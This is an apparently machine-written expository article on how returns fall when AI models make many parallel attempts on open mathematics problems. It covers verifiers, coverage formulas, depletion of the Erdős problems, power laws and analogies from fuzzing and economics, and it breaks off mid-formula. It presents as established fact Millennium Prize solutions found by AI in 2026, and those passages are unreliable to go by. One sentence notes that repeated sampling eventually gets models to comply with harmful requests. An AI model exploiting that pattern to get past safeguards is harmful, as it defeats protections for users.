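# Diminishing returns to cheap parallel search on open problems

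## What cheap parallel search is and what it is aimed at

Parallel search means running an AI system many times at once on open (unsolved) problems and keeping the answers that pass a check. It became a common way to attack open problems in mathematics between late 2025 and the end of 2026, as language models became able to write research-level proofs and the price of a single try settled between a few dollars and a few hundred. Some of these problems were small questions that nobody had looked at for decades, while others had already been the subject of many papers. Whether parallel search is worth the money depends on how often a try succeeds, what it costs, and how both figures change once the easier problems on a list have been solved.

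### Attempts and verifiers

An attempt is one independent run of an AI system on one problem with a fixed budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports a test on 68 hard problems. In each attempt, the system has a command line, a computer algebra program and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, and it works until it has an accepted proof or has used up $300 or 72 hours. Attempts are independent in that nothing passes from one to another. They all start from the same problem statement, but they differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.

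A verifier checks whether an answer is correct. In programming, it is usually a set of tests. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that should report whether any two numbers in a list are within a certain distance of each other. The model's code compares only neighbouring numbers. It passes three tests but fails the fourth, on the list 1, 5, 1.2, because the two close numbers are not adjacent. The tests reveal the mistake without anyone reading the code. Large-scale search depends on this kind of automatic checking, because if one attempt in a thousand succeeds, something has to pick it out.

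Grading is easy when the answer is known, because a program can compare a proposed answer with it. An open problem has no known answer, but there are three substitutes for one.

Some problems call for an object that is hard to find but quick to test. One example, from the research institute Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems, is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose symmetries form the group M23. Mathematicians have looked for one without success, but an ordinary computer can quickly test any candidate. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that most open problems instead call for a proof of a general statement. A test can confirm an object that someone has found, but if no such object exists, the search will keep failing without showing why. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems in its collection have no solution in the form requested.

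The second substitute is a proof checker. Lean is a programming language in which people (or AI systems) write mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Its shared library, Mathlib, contained over 250,000 theorems in December 2025, according to *AI for Mathematics* (2026). A proof that passes is correct if the statement in Lean matches the original question, which a person still has to confirm. When a proof relies on a result that Mathlib lacks, somebody has to prove that result in Lean too, so an AI system can find a correct argument and still fail the check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because Mathlib lacked results it relied on.

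When neither is available, referees have to read the answers. In the second round of First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set problems that they had solved but not published, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three assigned to each submission. Unlike a proof checker, they could ask for revisions to a flawed proof and judge its novelty. But their judgements are subjective, and the review has to be repeated for every new system. Referees' work also grows with each answer submitted, whereas a Lean check takes very little effort to repeat.

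### The chance of success and the cost of a solution

Let p be the single-attempt success rate, the chance that one attempt solves a given problem. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, k of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k, or coverage, is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem. For a list of problems, it is the share solved at least once in k attempts each. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, one more attempt after the first k adds p(1 − p)^k, which gets smaller as k grows. With p at 3%, ten attempts give a 26% chance of a solution, 23 give just over 50%, and a hundred give 95%. The first attempt adds three percentage points and the hundredth adds about 0.15.

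That fall is partly an illusion. The hundredth attempt adds little because an earlier one has probably succeeded already, and a searcher who stops at the first success will seldom have to pay for it. What such a searcher should expect to pay follows from a short sum. The first attempt is always necessary, the second is necessary with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on, and these add up to 1/p attempts. If each attempt costs c, the expected cost per solution is

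c/p.

At $300 an attempt and a success rate of 3%, the formula gives $10,000, the figure that Adamczewski and Bloom give for their own test. At the same price and a success rate of 0.1%, it gives $300,000. If p is zero, no budget is large enough. The formula slightly overstates the cost where $300 is a ceiling, since a successful attempt can finish early. It counts only inference, the computing used to run the model, and not the time people spend choosing the problem or reading the proof.

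Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) showed that putting an observed success rate straight into the formula gives a biased estimate of coverage. The usual remedy is to run n attempts, with n much larger than k, and count the number s that succeed. The estimate is then the share of all possible groups of k of these attempts that contain at least one success: 1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

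A more serious difficulty is that p differs from problem to problem. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of a list where half the problems have p = 0 and half have p = 1. Two attempts at each problem will solve half the list, but putting the average, p = 1/2, into the formula gives three quarters.

Average costs can mislead in the same way. Suppose a laboratory makes one $300 attempt at each of 100 problems and solves three. It has spent $30,000, so its average cost, total spending divided by all solutions, is $10,000. If every problem had a 3% chance of being solved on each attempt, a second pass over the remaining 97 should solve about three more at the same average cost. If three problems were certain to be solved and the other 97 had no chance, a second pass would solve nothing. The marginal cost, the extra spending needed for one more solution, is $10,000 in the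 first case and infinite in the second, even though the first pass gives the same result in both. Real lists presumably lie somewhere in between. The fall in yield that comes from having already solved the easier problems on a list is called depletion.

Attempts are also less independent than the formula requires. Runs of one model share the same training, so if one run misses an idea, the others will tend to miss it too. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that such correlation always lowers coverage, and that coverage levels off below 100% if the model never solves some of the problems. Coverage is also an upper limit on what a searcher can use, since it counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even when nobody can tell which. If a verifier picks out the correct answer only 88% of the time, the share of usable solutions cannot rise above 88%, no matter how many attempts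 the model makes.

### Many problems once, or one problem many times

Parallel search can mean making a single attempt at each of many problems or making many attempts at the same problem, and discussions of it often conflate the two. A campaign, meaning one organised round of attempts on a stated list with a stated model and budget, is usually closer to a single attempt at each problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind ran one campaign on 700 problems and another on 353 formal statements, and that OpenAI's release of October 2026 contained 372 results from about 4,000 problems.

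A campaign's success rate is an average over the problems on its list. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the chance of solving one problem in k independent attempts, each with probability p of success. A 3% success rate over a list therefore does not imply a 95% chance of solving any particular problem on it in a hundred attempts, because the successes may all come from a few easy problems.

Meir and colleagues worked out how to divide a fixed budget between the two uses. They compare a policy of staying with each problem until it is solved with a policy of making one attempt at each unsolved problem in turn, then going round again. In their illustration, with eight problems and 120 attempts, a searcher following the first policy uses up the rest of the budget on the third problem and never reaches the other five. They prove that the second policy gives the largest expected number of solved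 problems of any policy built on independent attempts, whatever the spread of difficulty. This is because a problem still unsolved after ten attempts is probably harder than one that nobody has tried. However, the theorem counts all problems as equally valuable, so it is of little help to somebody who wants one particular result.

### The Erdős problems

Researchers have mainly tested this kind of search on the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who posed hundreds of them in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on the website erdosproblems.com in 2023. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counted 1,221 problems in the database on 17 October 2026. Of these, 576 were resolved and 645 were open or otherwise unresolved, and 318 had a solution in Lean.

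The list's popularity is understandable, since most of the problems belong to number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done comparatively well, and volunteers had already translated hundreds of them into Lean. But the list is very uneven, and Bloom used to criticise its use as a benchmark for that reason. He and Adamczewski write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and were solved by straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. By contrast, the unit distance problem of 1946, which asks how often the same distance can occur among a set of points in the plane, was famous in its field and had a long record of partial results. A count of solved Erdős problems therefore means little unless one knows which problems were solved. Bloom seems to have expected the easy problems to be solved first. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems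 Are Falling to AI* quotes his hope that modern methods would clear up the obscure questions and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

The label "open" means only that nobody has told the site about a solution, so a problem labelled open may already be solved. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof for Problem 333 that he believed to be the first of its kind. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Google DeepMind's campaign on 700 problems produced four new solutions and found forgotten published solutions to nine more. Some problem statements are also vague. Problem 728 needed a precise interpretation before anyone could say what would count as a solution.

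By the end of 2025 attempts on the list had multiplied. In early January 2026 Barreto announced an AI solution to Problem 728. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own with no earlier solution in the literature. Google DeepMind published its two campaigns in January and May. On 20 May OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, and on 19 July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's model Claude. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) on 1 August, and Epoch AI published its benchmark of Erdős problems on 1 September. Later in September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and on 6 October it published several hundred results at once. Williams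 (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that on 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in Lean and found with Claude.

People who have followed these events draw three conclusions. Some think the easy problems are running out, so each further round of search will find less and take more effort. Others reply that better models keep bringing new problems within reach faster than search uses up the old ones. A third group thinks the limit is how quickly people can check and understand new results.

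They disagree on four points. The first is whether further attempts at a problem remain productive after the first few have failed. The second is whether the success rate has fallen from one campaign to the next, after allowing for changes in the models and the lists of problems. The third is whether solutions found by search contain new ideas or recombine techniques that mathematicians already had. The fourth is what a solution costs in full, and when one more attempt is still worth the money.

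## The view that the easy problems run out

The argument for diminishing returns starts from the fact that lists of open problems mix easy questions with very hard ones. A first round of search solves the problems that were easy for the model. A second round works on the problems that remain, which are harder on average, so each solution takes more search. The best-known version of this argument dates from early 2026, when AI systems had helped solve a few dozen Erdős problems.

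### Tao's long tail and Bloom's hard core

Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote on 17 January that the true success rate of AI tools on the Erdős problems was only "a percentage point or two". He took the figure from a public record in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven logged failures as well as successes. With over 600 problems open, even this rate produced a fair number of solutions, but the problems solved were overwhelmingly at the easy end, and Tao saw no sign that the median problem was within reach.

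Tao's explanation was that the list has a long tail of obscure problems that hardly anyone has studied. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* reports his warning that even if a problem had been open for fifty years, quite possibly nobody had seriously tried to solve it. Many of these problems have straightforward solutions, and autonomous AI suits them because it can work through hundreds of them. In another post that month, Tao described a trade-off between how much AI contributed to a solution and how difficult or novel the solution was. The solutions that AI found entirely alone were short and largely followed a standard technique. In the difficult papers, mathematicians did most of the work by traditional means and used AI for tasks such as writing code, finding references and making pictures.

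By March the easy problems seemed to have run out. Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had helped solve about fifty Erdős problems, almost all with basically no earlier literature, but that the run of solutions by AI alone had stopped after a month. He knew of three separate attempts to use leading models on every open problem at once. They had produced some minor observations and found a few solutions that were already in the literature. Tao compared the models to machines that can jump two metres in a dark mountain range. They soon reach the tops of the lowest walls but still can't reach the tops of the mile-high cliffs. He thought that models might solve a few more problems after their next big advance.

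Those three sweeps are better evidence for depletion than the 1–2% figure, which is only an average over the list. If every problem had a 1–2% chance of being solved on each attempt, a sweep of 600 problems should have solved six to twelve, and three sweeps in a row would almost never have solved none. All three solved none, which fits a list whose few easy problems had already been solved.

By a rough calculation, the average success rate on the remaining problems was probably below 0.17%. If each sweep made one attempt per problem, the three together made about 1,800 attempts, and a higher rate would have produced at least one solution more than 95% of the time. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because the three groups probably used similar models, which tend to fail on the same problems. Even so, the rate was probably well below the one Tao had quoted in January.

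Thomas Bloom hoped that the obscure problems would be cleared away and leave a hard core, which he thought could "serve to demonstrate the limits of our knowledge". This seems to predate the AI results. Quanta Magazine's account of how he started the list in early 2023 takes the hope from an undated blog post. He seems to have had mathematicians in mind, since using a language model on the problems was still a remote idea.

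Both men's views had shifted by September 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom still described many of the problems that AI had solved as obscure. But they called its solutions to problems 90 (the unit distance problem), 146 and 183 a "watershed moment", because all three were famous and had been the subject of many papers. These problems were surely in the hard core of Bloom's list, if it had one. Both men also allowed that some of the famous problems still open might have surprisingly simple solutions. A problem's reputation among mathematicians is therefore only a rough guide to its p for a given model.

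In March, Tao described a stock of problems that were too hard for the models. By September he was worried that AI would use up the problems worth working on. Willison (2026) quotes him as writing that good open problems are "being mined in a non-renewable fashion" and may become scarce. Both worries are about depletion, but only the March one implies that search has already become less productive.

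### A pool of 1,000 problems

A made-up example shows how depletion raises the cost of a solution. Suppose a pool contains 1,000 open problems. Fifty are easy for the model, with p = 20%, 150 are hard, with p = 1%, and the other 800 are out of reach, with p = 0. Nobody knows in advance which are which. Each attempt costs $300, and in each round the searcher tries every unsolved problem once.

The first round costs 1,000 × $300 = $300,000. It should solve 50 × 0.20 = 10 easy problems and 150 × 0.01 = 1.5 hard ones, or 11.5 in all, at about $26,000 each. The success rate is 1.15%, which happens to fall within Tao's range.

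That leaves 40 easy problems, 148.5 hard ones and the 800 that are out of reach. The second round needs 988.5 attempts and costs about $297,000. It should solve 8 easy problems and about 1.5 hard ones, at about $31,000 per solution. At the start of round n, 50 × 0.8^(n−1) easy problems and 150 × 0.99^(n−1) hard ones are left. By round ten, these numbers have fallen to 6.7 and 137. That round costs about $283,000 and yields about 2.7 solutions (1.34 easy and 1.37 hard), at about $104,000 per solution.

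| Round | Problems still unsolved | Cost of the round | Expected solutions | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | $300,000 | 11.5 | $26,000 |
| 2 | 989 | $297,000 | 9.5 | $31,000 |
| 5 | 965 | $289,000 | 5.5 | $52,000 |
| 10 | 944 | $283,000 | 2.7 | $104,000 |
| 20 | 925 | $277,000 | 1.4 | $201,000 |
| 50 | 892 | $268,000 | 0.9 | $292,000 |

By the formula c/p, solving an easy problem costs $1,500 in attempts on average and solving a hard one costs $30,000, and these averages stay the same in every round. But the share of solutions that come from easy problems falls from 87% in the first round to about half in the tenth and a tenth in the twentieth.

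The 800 hopeless problems account for most of the spending, at $240,000 a round. If the searcher could remove them beforehand, a solution would cost much less, about $5,200 in round one and $15,900 in round ten. The cost would still triple because removing them would not stop depletion.

Over the first ten rounds, the searcher spends about $2.9 million and solves 59 problems, an average of $49,000 each. A solution in the tenth round costs more than twice that, so a searcher who looked only at the average would badly underestimate the cost of the next one. After a hundred rounds and $27 million, the searcher has solved about 145 problems, and the total can never exceed 200.

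### From exponential gains to a power law

Real pools have many more than three levels of difficulty. How quickly returns fall depends on how many problems have a very small p. For a single problem, the chance of no solution after k attempts, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, because each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p.

A whole set of problems behaves differently, as Brown and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys*. They drew up to 10,000 answers to each problem in two standard tests, one of grade-school word problems and one of competition mathematics. *When More Sampling Hurts* reanalyses their logs. On the competition problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right in 27% of attempts. After 10,000 attempts per problem, its coverage, the share of problems it had answered correctly at least once, reached 98%.

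However, coverage rose slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* reports that the negative logarithm of coverage fell as a power law in the number of attempts k, in proportion to k^(−α) for a positive constant α. When coverage is close to 100%, this quantity nearly equals the share of problems still unsolved, so that share also follows a power law. Researchers found the same pattern when they repeatedly tried to get models to comply with harmful requests.

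This was puzzling, since the chance of failure on each separate problem falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* traces the power law to the spread of difficulty, and in particular to a tail of problems with tiny success rates. Meir and colleagues give a short derivation. Let P(p) describe how the success rates are spread over the pool. The unsolved share after k attempts at each problem is the average of (1 − p)^k:

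U(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k P(p) dp.

Suppose that for small p the spread has the form P(p) ≈ A·p^(α−1), where A and α are positive constants. Now substitute z = pk. When k is large, (1 − z/k)^k is close to e^(−z), and the integral becomes

U(k) ≈ A·k^(−α) ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) z^(α−1) dz = A·Γ(α)·k^(−α).

The gamma function Γ(α) is constant for fixed α, so the unsolved share falls as k^(−α). Intuitively, after k attempts at each problem, the model has solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. Doubling the attempts mainly solves additional problems with p between 1/(2k) and 1/k. If α is small, many problems have p far below that range, so the unsolved share hardly falls.

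The simplest case is a pool whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives α = 1. The unsolved share after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), so it takes 99 attempts per problem to bring it down to 1%. If every problem had the average rate of 50%, seven attempts would be enough. In the evenly spread pool, round k solves 1/k − 1/(k + 1) of the original problems, or one for every k + 1 attempts. At $300 an attempt, a solution costs $600 in the first round, $3,300 in the tenth and $30,300 in the hundredth, and the cost keeps rising without limit even though no problem in the pool is impossible.

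The two laws differ most clearly in how many more attempts it takes to halve the unsolved share. If every problem has the same p, each halving takes a fixed number of further attempts per problem. With p at 3%, that number is about 23, whether the searcher has already made ten attempts at each problem or a thousand. Under a power law, each halving multiplies the total number of attempts by 2^(1/α). The total has to double if α = 1, quadruple if α = 1/2, and grow 32-fold if α = 0.2. With α = 1/2, for example, a searcher who has made 100 attempts per problem would need 400 in total for the next halving and 1,600 for the one after that.

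According to Meir and colleagues, measurements on several models and problem sets usually find α below 1. In that range, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen problem is infinite, because a few extremely hard problems dominate the average.

In the pool of 1,000, coverage cannot exceed 20%, because the model cannot solve 800 of the problems. Once the easy problems are solved, the number of unsolved hard ones shrinks by 1% a round. The pool does not follow a power law, because that needs a continuous tail of problems with smaller and smaller success rates, and this pool has only three levels of difficulty.

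The measurements behind the law come from problems with known answers, and the models eventually solved nearly all of them. Nobody has established α or the level of the ceiling for a list of open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom call for systematic work on how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts. Still, there is evidence that each problem has a fixed p for a given model. *When More Sampling Hurts* examined five separate sessions in which a small model made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems, and each problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions.

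### The same pattern in software testing

The closest result from another field concerns fuzzing, which tests software by running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. A crash serves as the verifier. By 2020, Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines for over three years and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other open-source projects. Developers fix the bugs that fuzzing finds, so fewer easy ones remain. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) asked how many more bugs additional machines would find.

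Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. The largest set contained 263 programs with 58.3 million lines of code, and they fuzzed each program four times for six hours. They fuzzed a smaller set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, twenty times. They simulated additional machines by dividing the recorded time of each discovery by the number of machines, so a crash after 80 minutes on one machine counted as a crash after ten minutes on eight. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly and without overhead, which makes large numbers of machines look more effective than they would be in practice.

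With twice as many machines, the fuzzers found the same bugs in half the time. But within a fixed time, each doubling added only about the same number of new bugs, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of extra bugs. For the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained 97–99% of the variation. The fit was looser in tests with the second fuzzer, ranging from 73% to almost 100% depending on the program and measure.

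Böhme and Falk illustrate the result with an imaginary case. Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding new bugs, so the company uses 2.5 million machines for a month and finds five critical bugs. After Google fixes them, an attacker with 250 million machines would find at most five more in a month.

This pattern would arise if as many bugs had a success rate between 1/2,000 and 1/1,000 per attempt as between 1/4,000 and 1/2,000, and so on down the scale. Each doubling of attempts would then bring roughly one more band of bugs within reach, and every band would contain the same number of bugs. This is the limit of the power law as α approaches zero.

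Applied to open problems, the first result means that running a campaign on twice as many machines halves the time it takes but uses the same total computation. Adding machines does not reduce the computation needed to find the next new solution. The comparison is more worrying for problem-solvers because a fuzzer keeps every input that reaches new code and builds further inputs from it, whereas independent attempts at a problem do not build on one another. Even with that advantage, fuzzing needed exponentially more computation to keep making new discoveries. However, the experiments used the same fuzzers throughout, so they cannot show what a better one would have found.

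### Research as a series of draws

The economist Samuel Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, describes research in general in similar terms, as a series of random draws from a distribution of possible techniques. A draw is useful only if it beats the best technique found so far. When the distribution stays fixed, the last of n draws is as likely as any other to be the best, so the chance that it sets a new record is 1/n. The expected number of records after n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 2.9 after ten draws, 5.2 after a hundred and 7.5 after a thousand.

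Each tenfold increase in research thus adds about 2.3 useful discoveries, much as each doubling of machines finds a fixed number of additional bugs. The causes differ slightly, because in Kortum's model the standard a new technique has to beat keeps rising, while in a pool of problems the easy ones run out.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom, with Jones and colleagues, looked for falling returns by comparing historical rates of progress in several fields with the number of researchers in each. The density of computer chips had kept doubling at a fairly steady pace, but a doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine.

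Unlike the pool of 1,000 problems, this evidence shows that better tools do not always make up for depletion. Chip engineers had far better tools than their predecessors in the 1970s, and they still needed many more people for the same proportional gain. Progress in chips became more expensive, but it continued for decades because companies kept adding researchers. The study also measures human effort, which firms cannot multiply as quickly or as cheaply as computing.

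### What has to stay fixed

The pool example and the power law both assume that nobody adds new problems and that each problem's p never changes. The second assumption rules out a better model, new tools or a better prompt. The Erdős list is fairly close to a fixed pool, since Erdős died in 1996, although Bloom kept adding problems he found in the papers.

If the supply of problems were endless, returns would not have to fall. Meir and colleagues show that a searcher who moves on after each failed attempt would then solve problems in proportion to the money spent. In the example, a searcher who tried 1,000 fresh problems once each in every round would keep finding 11.5 solutions per round, at $26,000 per solution. Fresh problems are not hard to find. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a benchmark of 492 conjectures translated automatically into Lean from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences,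 but they call its mathematical significance uncertain. A larger pool may therefore sustain the number of solutions while making the average solution less interesting.

Changing the searcher can matter even more. Suppose that after ten rounds on the original pool, a better model raises p on the remaining hard problems from 1% to 20% and nothing else changes. The eleventh round would then yield about 28 solutions at about $10,000 each, well under half the cost per solution in round one.

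## The view that better models keep renewing the supply

The pool of 1,000 problems ran down because the searcher used the same model in every round. Real searchers change models, and people who doubt that returns will keep falling think this matters more than depletion. In their view, once searchers use up the problems that suit one model, the next model can solve others. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took this view of the results that OpenAI published in August. He expected AI to start solving other types of problem soon too.

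### The pool after round ten

After ten rounds, the searcher in the example had solved 59 problems, and the latest solutions had cost $104,000 each. With the same model, an eleventh round should yield only 2.4 solutions, at about $116,000 each. If a new model instead comes out at the same $300 an attempt and has p = 5% on 200 of the 800 hopeless problems, the round should solve ten of those 200 as well as the 2.4 expected from the old model. Trying all 941 unsolved problems costs about $282,000, so the 12.4 solutions would cost about $23,000 each, less than in the first round.

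The cost per solution depends on how many problems the new model opens and on the price of an attempt. If the model opens only 50 problems, a solution costs about $57,000. It has to open about 170 to match the first round's $26,000, but only six to keep the cost in round eleven from rising above round ten's. If the new model costs $600 an attempt, the $23,000 per solution becomes $45,000.

The supply of newly solvable problems then shrinks as the earlier supply did. By the fifth round with the new model, a solution again takes more search than it did in round one. The table compares three cases: no new model, one new model in round 11, and a new model every ten rounds, each making another 200 hopeless problems solvable.

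| Round | No new model | One new model | A new model every ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $104,000 | $104,000 | $104,000 |
| 11 | $116,000 | $23,000 | $23,000 |
| 21 | $206,000 | $35,000 | $15,000 |
| 31 | $244,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| 41 | $269,000 | $71,000 | $7,000 |

In the last column the cost keeps falling, even though the fourth new model makes the last of the hopeless problems solvable. If the first new model arrived only in round 51, the searcher would have spent about $11 million on rounds 11 to 50 and solved about 50 problems, at over $200,000 each. The searcher would have done better to stop after round ten and wait for the new model.

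### Solutions that lead to other solutions

Even without a new model, p can rise when the solution to one problem supplies the method for another. In August OpenAI listed five papers that had followed from its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May.

These papers draw on the same part of number theory. Adding the roots of a polynomial to the rational numbers gives a number field. Adding √5, for example, gives all numbers p + q√5 with p and q rational. This field has degree 2, because each number in it needs two rational coordinates. In a suitable field of degree d, there are d ways to read each element as a real number, so the field's version of the whole numbers forms a grid in d-dimensional space. A mathematician can build a set in that grid and then use one of the d readings to place it on the real line, which preserves sums and products. Martinet proved in 1978 that such fields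 exist with arbitrarily large degree and grids that stay fairly dense. The savings from each dimension multiply together. Halving a quantity once per dimension divides it by 2^d, which amounts to a fixed power of the set's size because the set also grows exponentially with d.

Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, used this to disprove another of Erdős's conjectures. It concerns how many different sums and products can be made from pairs of numbers in a set of n numbers. The numbers from 1 to n have only 2n − 1 different sums but nearly n² different products, and for powers of two it is the other way round. Erdős conjectured that no set can keep both counts well below n². Bloom, Sawin and colleagues constructed sets of real numbers for which both counts are at most n^(2−c), where c is a tiny positive constant. They write that OpenAI's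 result inspired them to revisit the idea of using fields of large degree. The proof was almost entirely their own work, though they used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board in the early stages.

On 1 June, twelve days after OpenAI's announcement, Cosmin Pohoata announced a counterexample to a conjecture of Elekes about how many values a polynomial must take on a set of numbers. Pohoata (2026) explains in *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* that the construction combines ingredients from both earlier disproofs. He thinks the mechanism could produce similar examples throughout combinatorics and number theory.

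The method has also been used in computer science. In *Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH*, Saha, Xu and Ye (2026) studied how quickly an algorithm can find the two points furthest apart among n points. Comparing every pair takes about n² steps, and the known shortcuts save less as the number of dimensions grows. Under a standard hypothesis about computation, earlier work had shown that no algorithm does much better than n² once the dimension grows at a certain extremely slow rate. Saha and colleagues proved the same for essentially any growing dimension. The older proof needed many small primes, and there are too few of them among the ordinary integers. In the number fields from the unit distance proof, a single small prime splits into many factors that can be used instead.

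Saha and colleagues gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro the unit distance proof and asked it to use the idea to improve the older bound. The model failed at first, but succeeded after several rounds of encouragement and AI-written feedback. When they checked the key lemma in Lean, they also built on an existing Lean version of the unit distance proof.

Goh and Hatami (2026), in *Communication complexity of point-line incidences over the reals*, started from the sum-product disproof instead. They studied a problem in which one person knows a line, another knows a point, and the two want to find out whether the point lies on the line while exchanging as few bits as possible. Goh and Hatami found an arrangement in which a few bits are enough if the two people share random numbers. Without randomness, the number of bits needed grows in proportion to the length of the inputs, even if the two can test whether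 any two strings are equal. This is the largest gap possible. In August, *Discrepancy of geometric incidences* (2026) extended their ideas to higher dimensions. It was three steps removed from a result that was then less than four months old.

It is less clear that the later solutions needed the earlier ones. In *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, Huang (2026) told the model that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers and that mathematicians had accepted a proof, then asked for one. The model had no web access and predated both disproofs. It produced a correct proof in seven of eight runs, and all seven used number fields of growing degree. The ingredients were therefore already available to a public model. The unit distance result seems to have supplied a reason to look for a counterexample, as did Huang's prompt. Huang suggests that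 a searcher without the hint could ask for a proof and a disproof in separate runs, at about twice the cost. That may be too optimistic, since the prompt also said that a proof existed.

### New questions

Solving problems also raises new ones. The disproof of the sum-product conjecture left open how small the larger of two counts, the distinct sums and the distinct products of a set of n numbers, can be. The best lower bound is about n^1.336, and Bloom, Sawin and colleagues sketch an upper bound only just below n². They also note that the conjecture may still hold in number fields of bounded degree. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) addressed one version of that question in October.

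Whether new questions can keep a pool full depends on how many there are and how hard they are. In the first round of the example, the searcher solved ten easy problems. If new questions are as hard on average as the original list, only one in twenty is easy, so it takes 200 of them to replace those ten. That is about 17 new questions for every solution, and most would be hopeless and add to the cost of every later round. If the new questions are close to a method that has just worked, the searcher would need far fewer. Some questions are also more interesting than others. Henry Yuen, who had spent years on one of the problems that OpenAI solved in August, wrote that he liked plenty of problems but that it was "not so easy to find a favorite problem".

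### Longer attempts

A problem's p also depends on how much a searcher spends on each attempt. According to OpenAI, the tokens needed to find its ten August results would have cost about $2,000, or $200 a result. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, wrote that it had also tried other major problems without success, but that it hadn't spent much on each one and could use much more computing per problem. The August results included none of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In September, OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, and in November, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude.

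A long attempt that costs ten times as much as a short one is better only if it succeeds more often than ten short attempts together. When short attempts rarely succeed, the long attempt needs nearly ten times their success rate. When short attempts have no chance, a long attempt with any chance of success is better. At $3,000 an attempt and a 5% success rate, solving a problem that short attempts could not solve would cost $60,000 on average.

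Persistence may help. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American on the unit distance disproof, thought AI systems could "play for longer and in more treacherous waters than mathematicians". In two of Huang's eight runs, the model began with a plan that did not work. In one, it returned to a workable approach after a long second stage. In the other, it never did, and that run used more computing than any of the successful ones.

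### Combinations and the capacity to test them

Ideas might not run out if, as Weitzman (1998) argues in *Recombinant Growth*, new ideas are combinations of old ones, much as new plant varieties come from crossing existing ones. Each useful combination can then be combined with others. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 possible pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield 61 more. A few rounds later there are 153 million untested pairs. At $1 million a test, the entire American economy of 2020 could have paid for only 21 million tests a year.

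From that point on, progress depends on how many combinations people can test. For Weitzman, the ultimate limit is "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form". This supports the case for renewal, because cheap attempts and automatic verifiers increase the capacity to test. But the example assumes that the share of useful combinations stays at 1%. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine.

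*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) explains how progress can stay steady even as improvements become extremely rare among the possible combinations of existing ingredients. In Kortum's model of random draws, doubling the number of draws adds about 0.7 to the expected number of records. If each draw is a combination of ingredients, one extra ingredient doubles the number of possible draws, so it also adds about 0.7. The argument's weak point is its assumption that sorting through all the combinations takes no resources and only developing the promising ones does.

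Nobody can do that by brute force. Just 266 ideas have about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, suggest that AI can act as a guide by predicting which combinations are worth testing. In their model, a researcher who could form Z combinations makes discoveries in proportion to

(Z^θ − 1)/θ,

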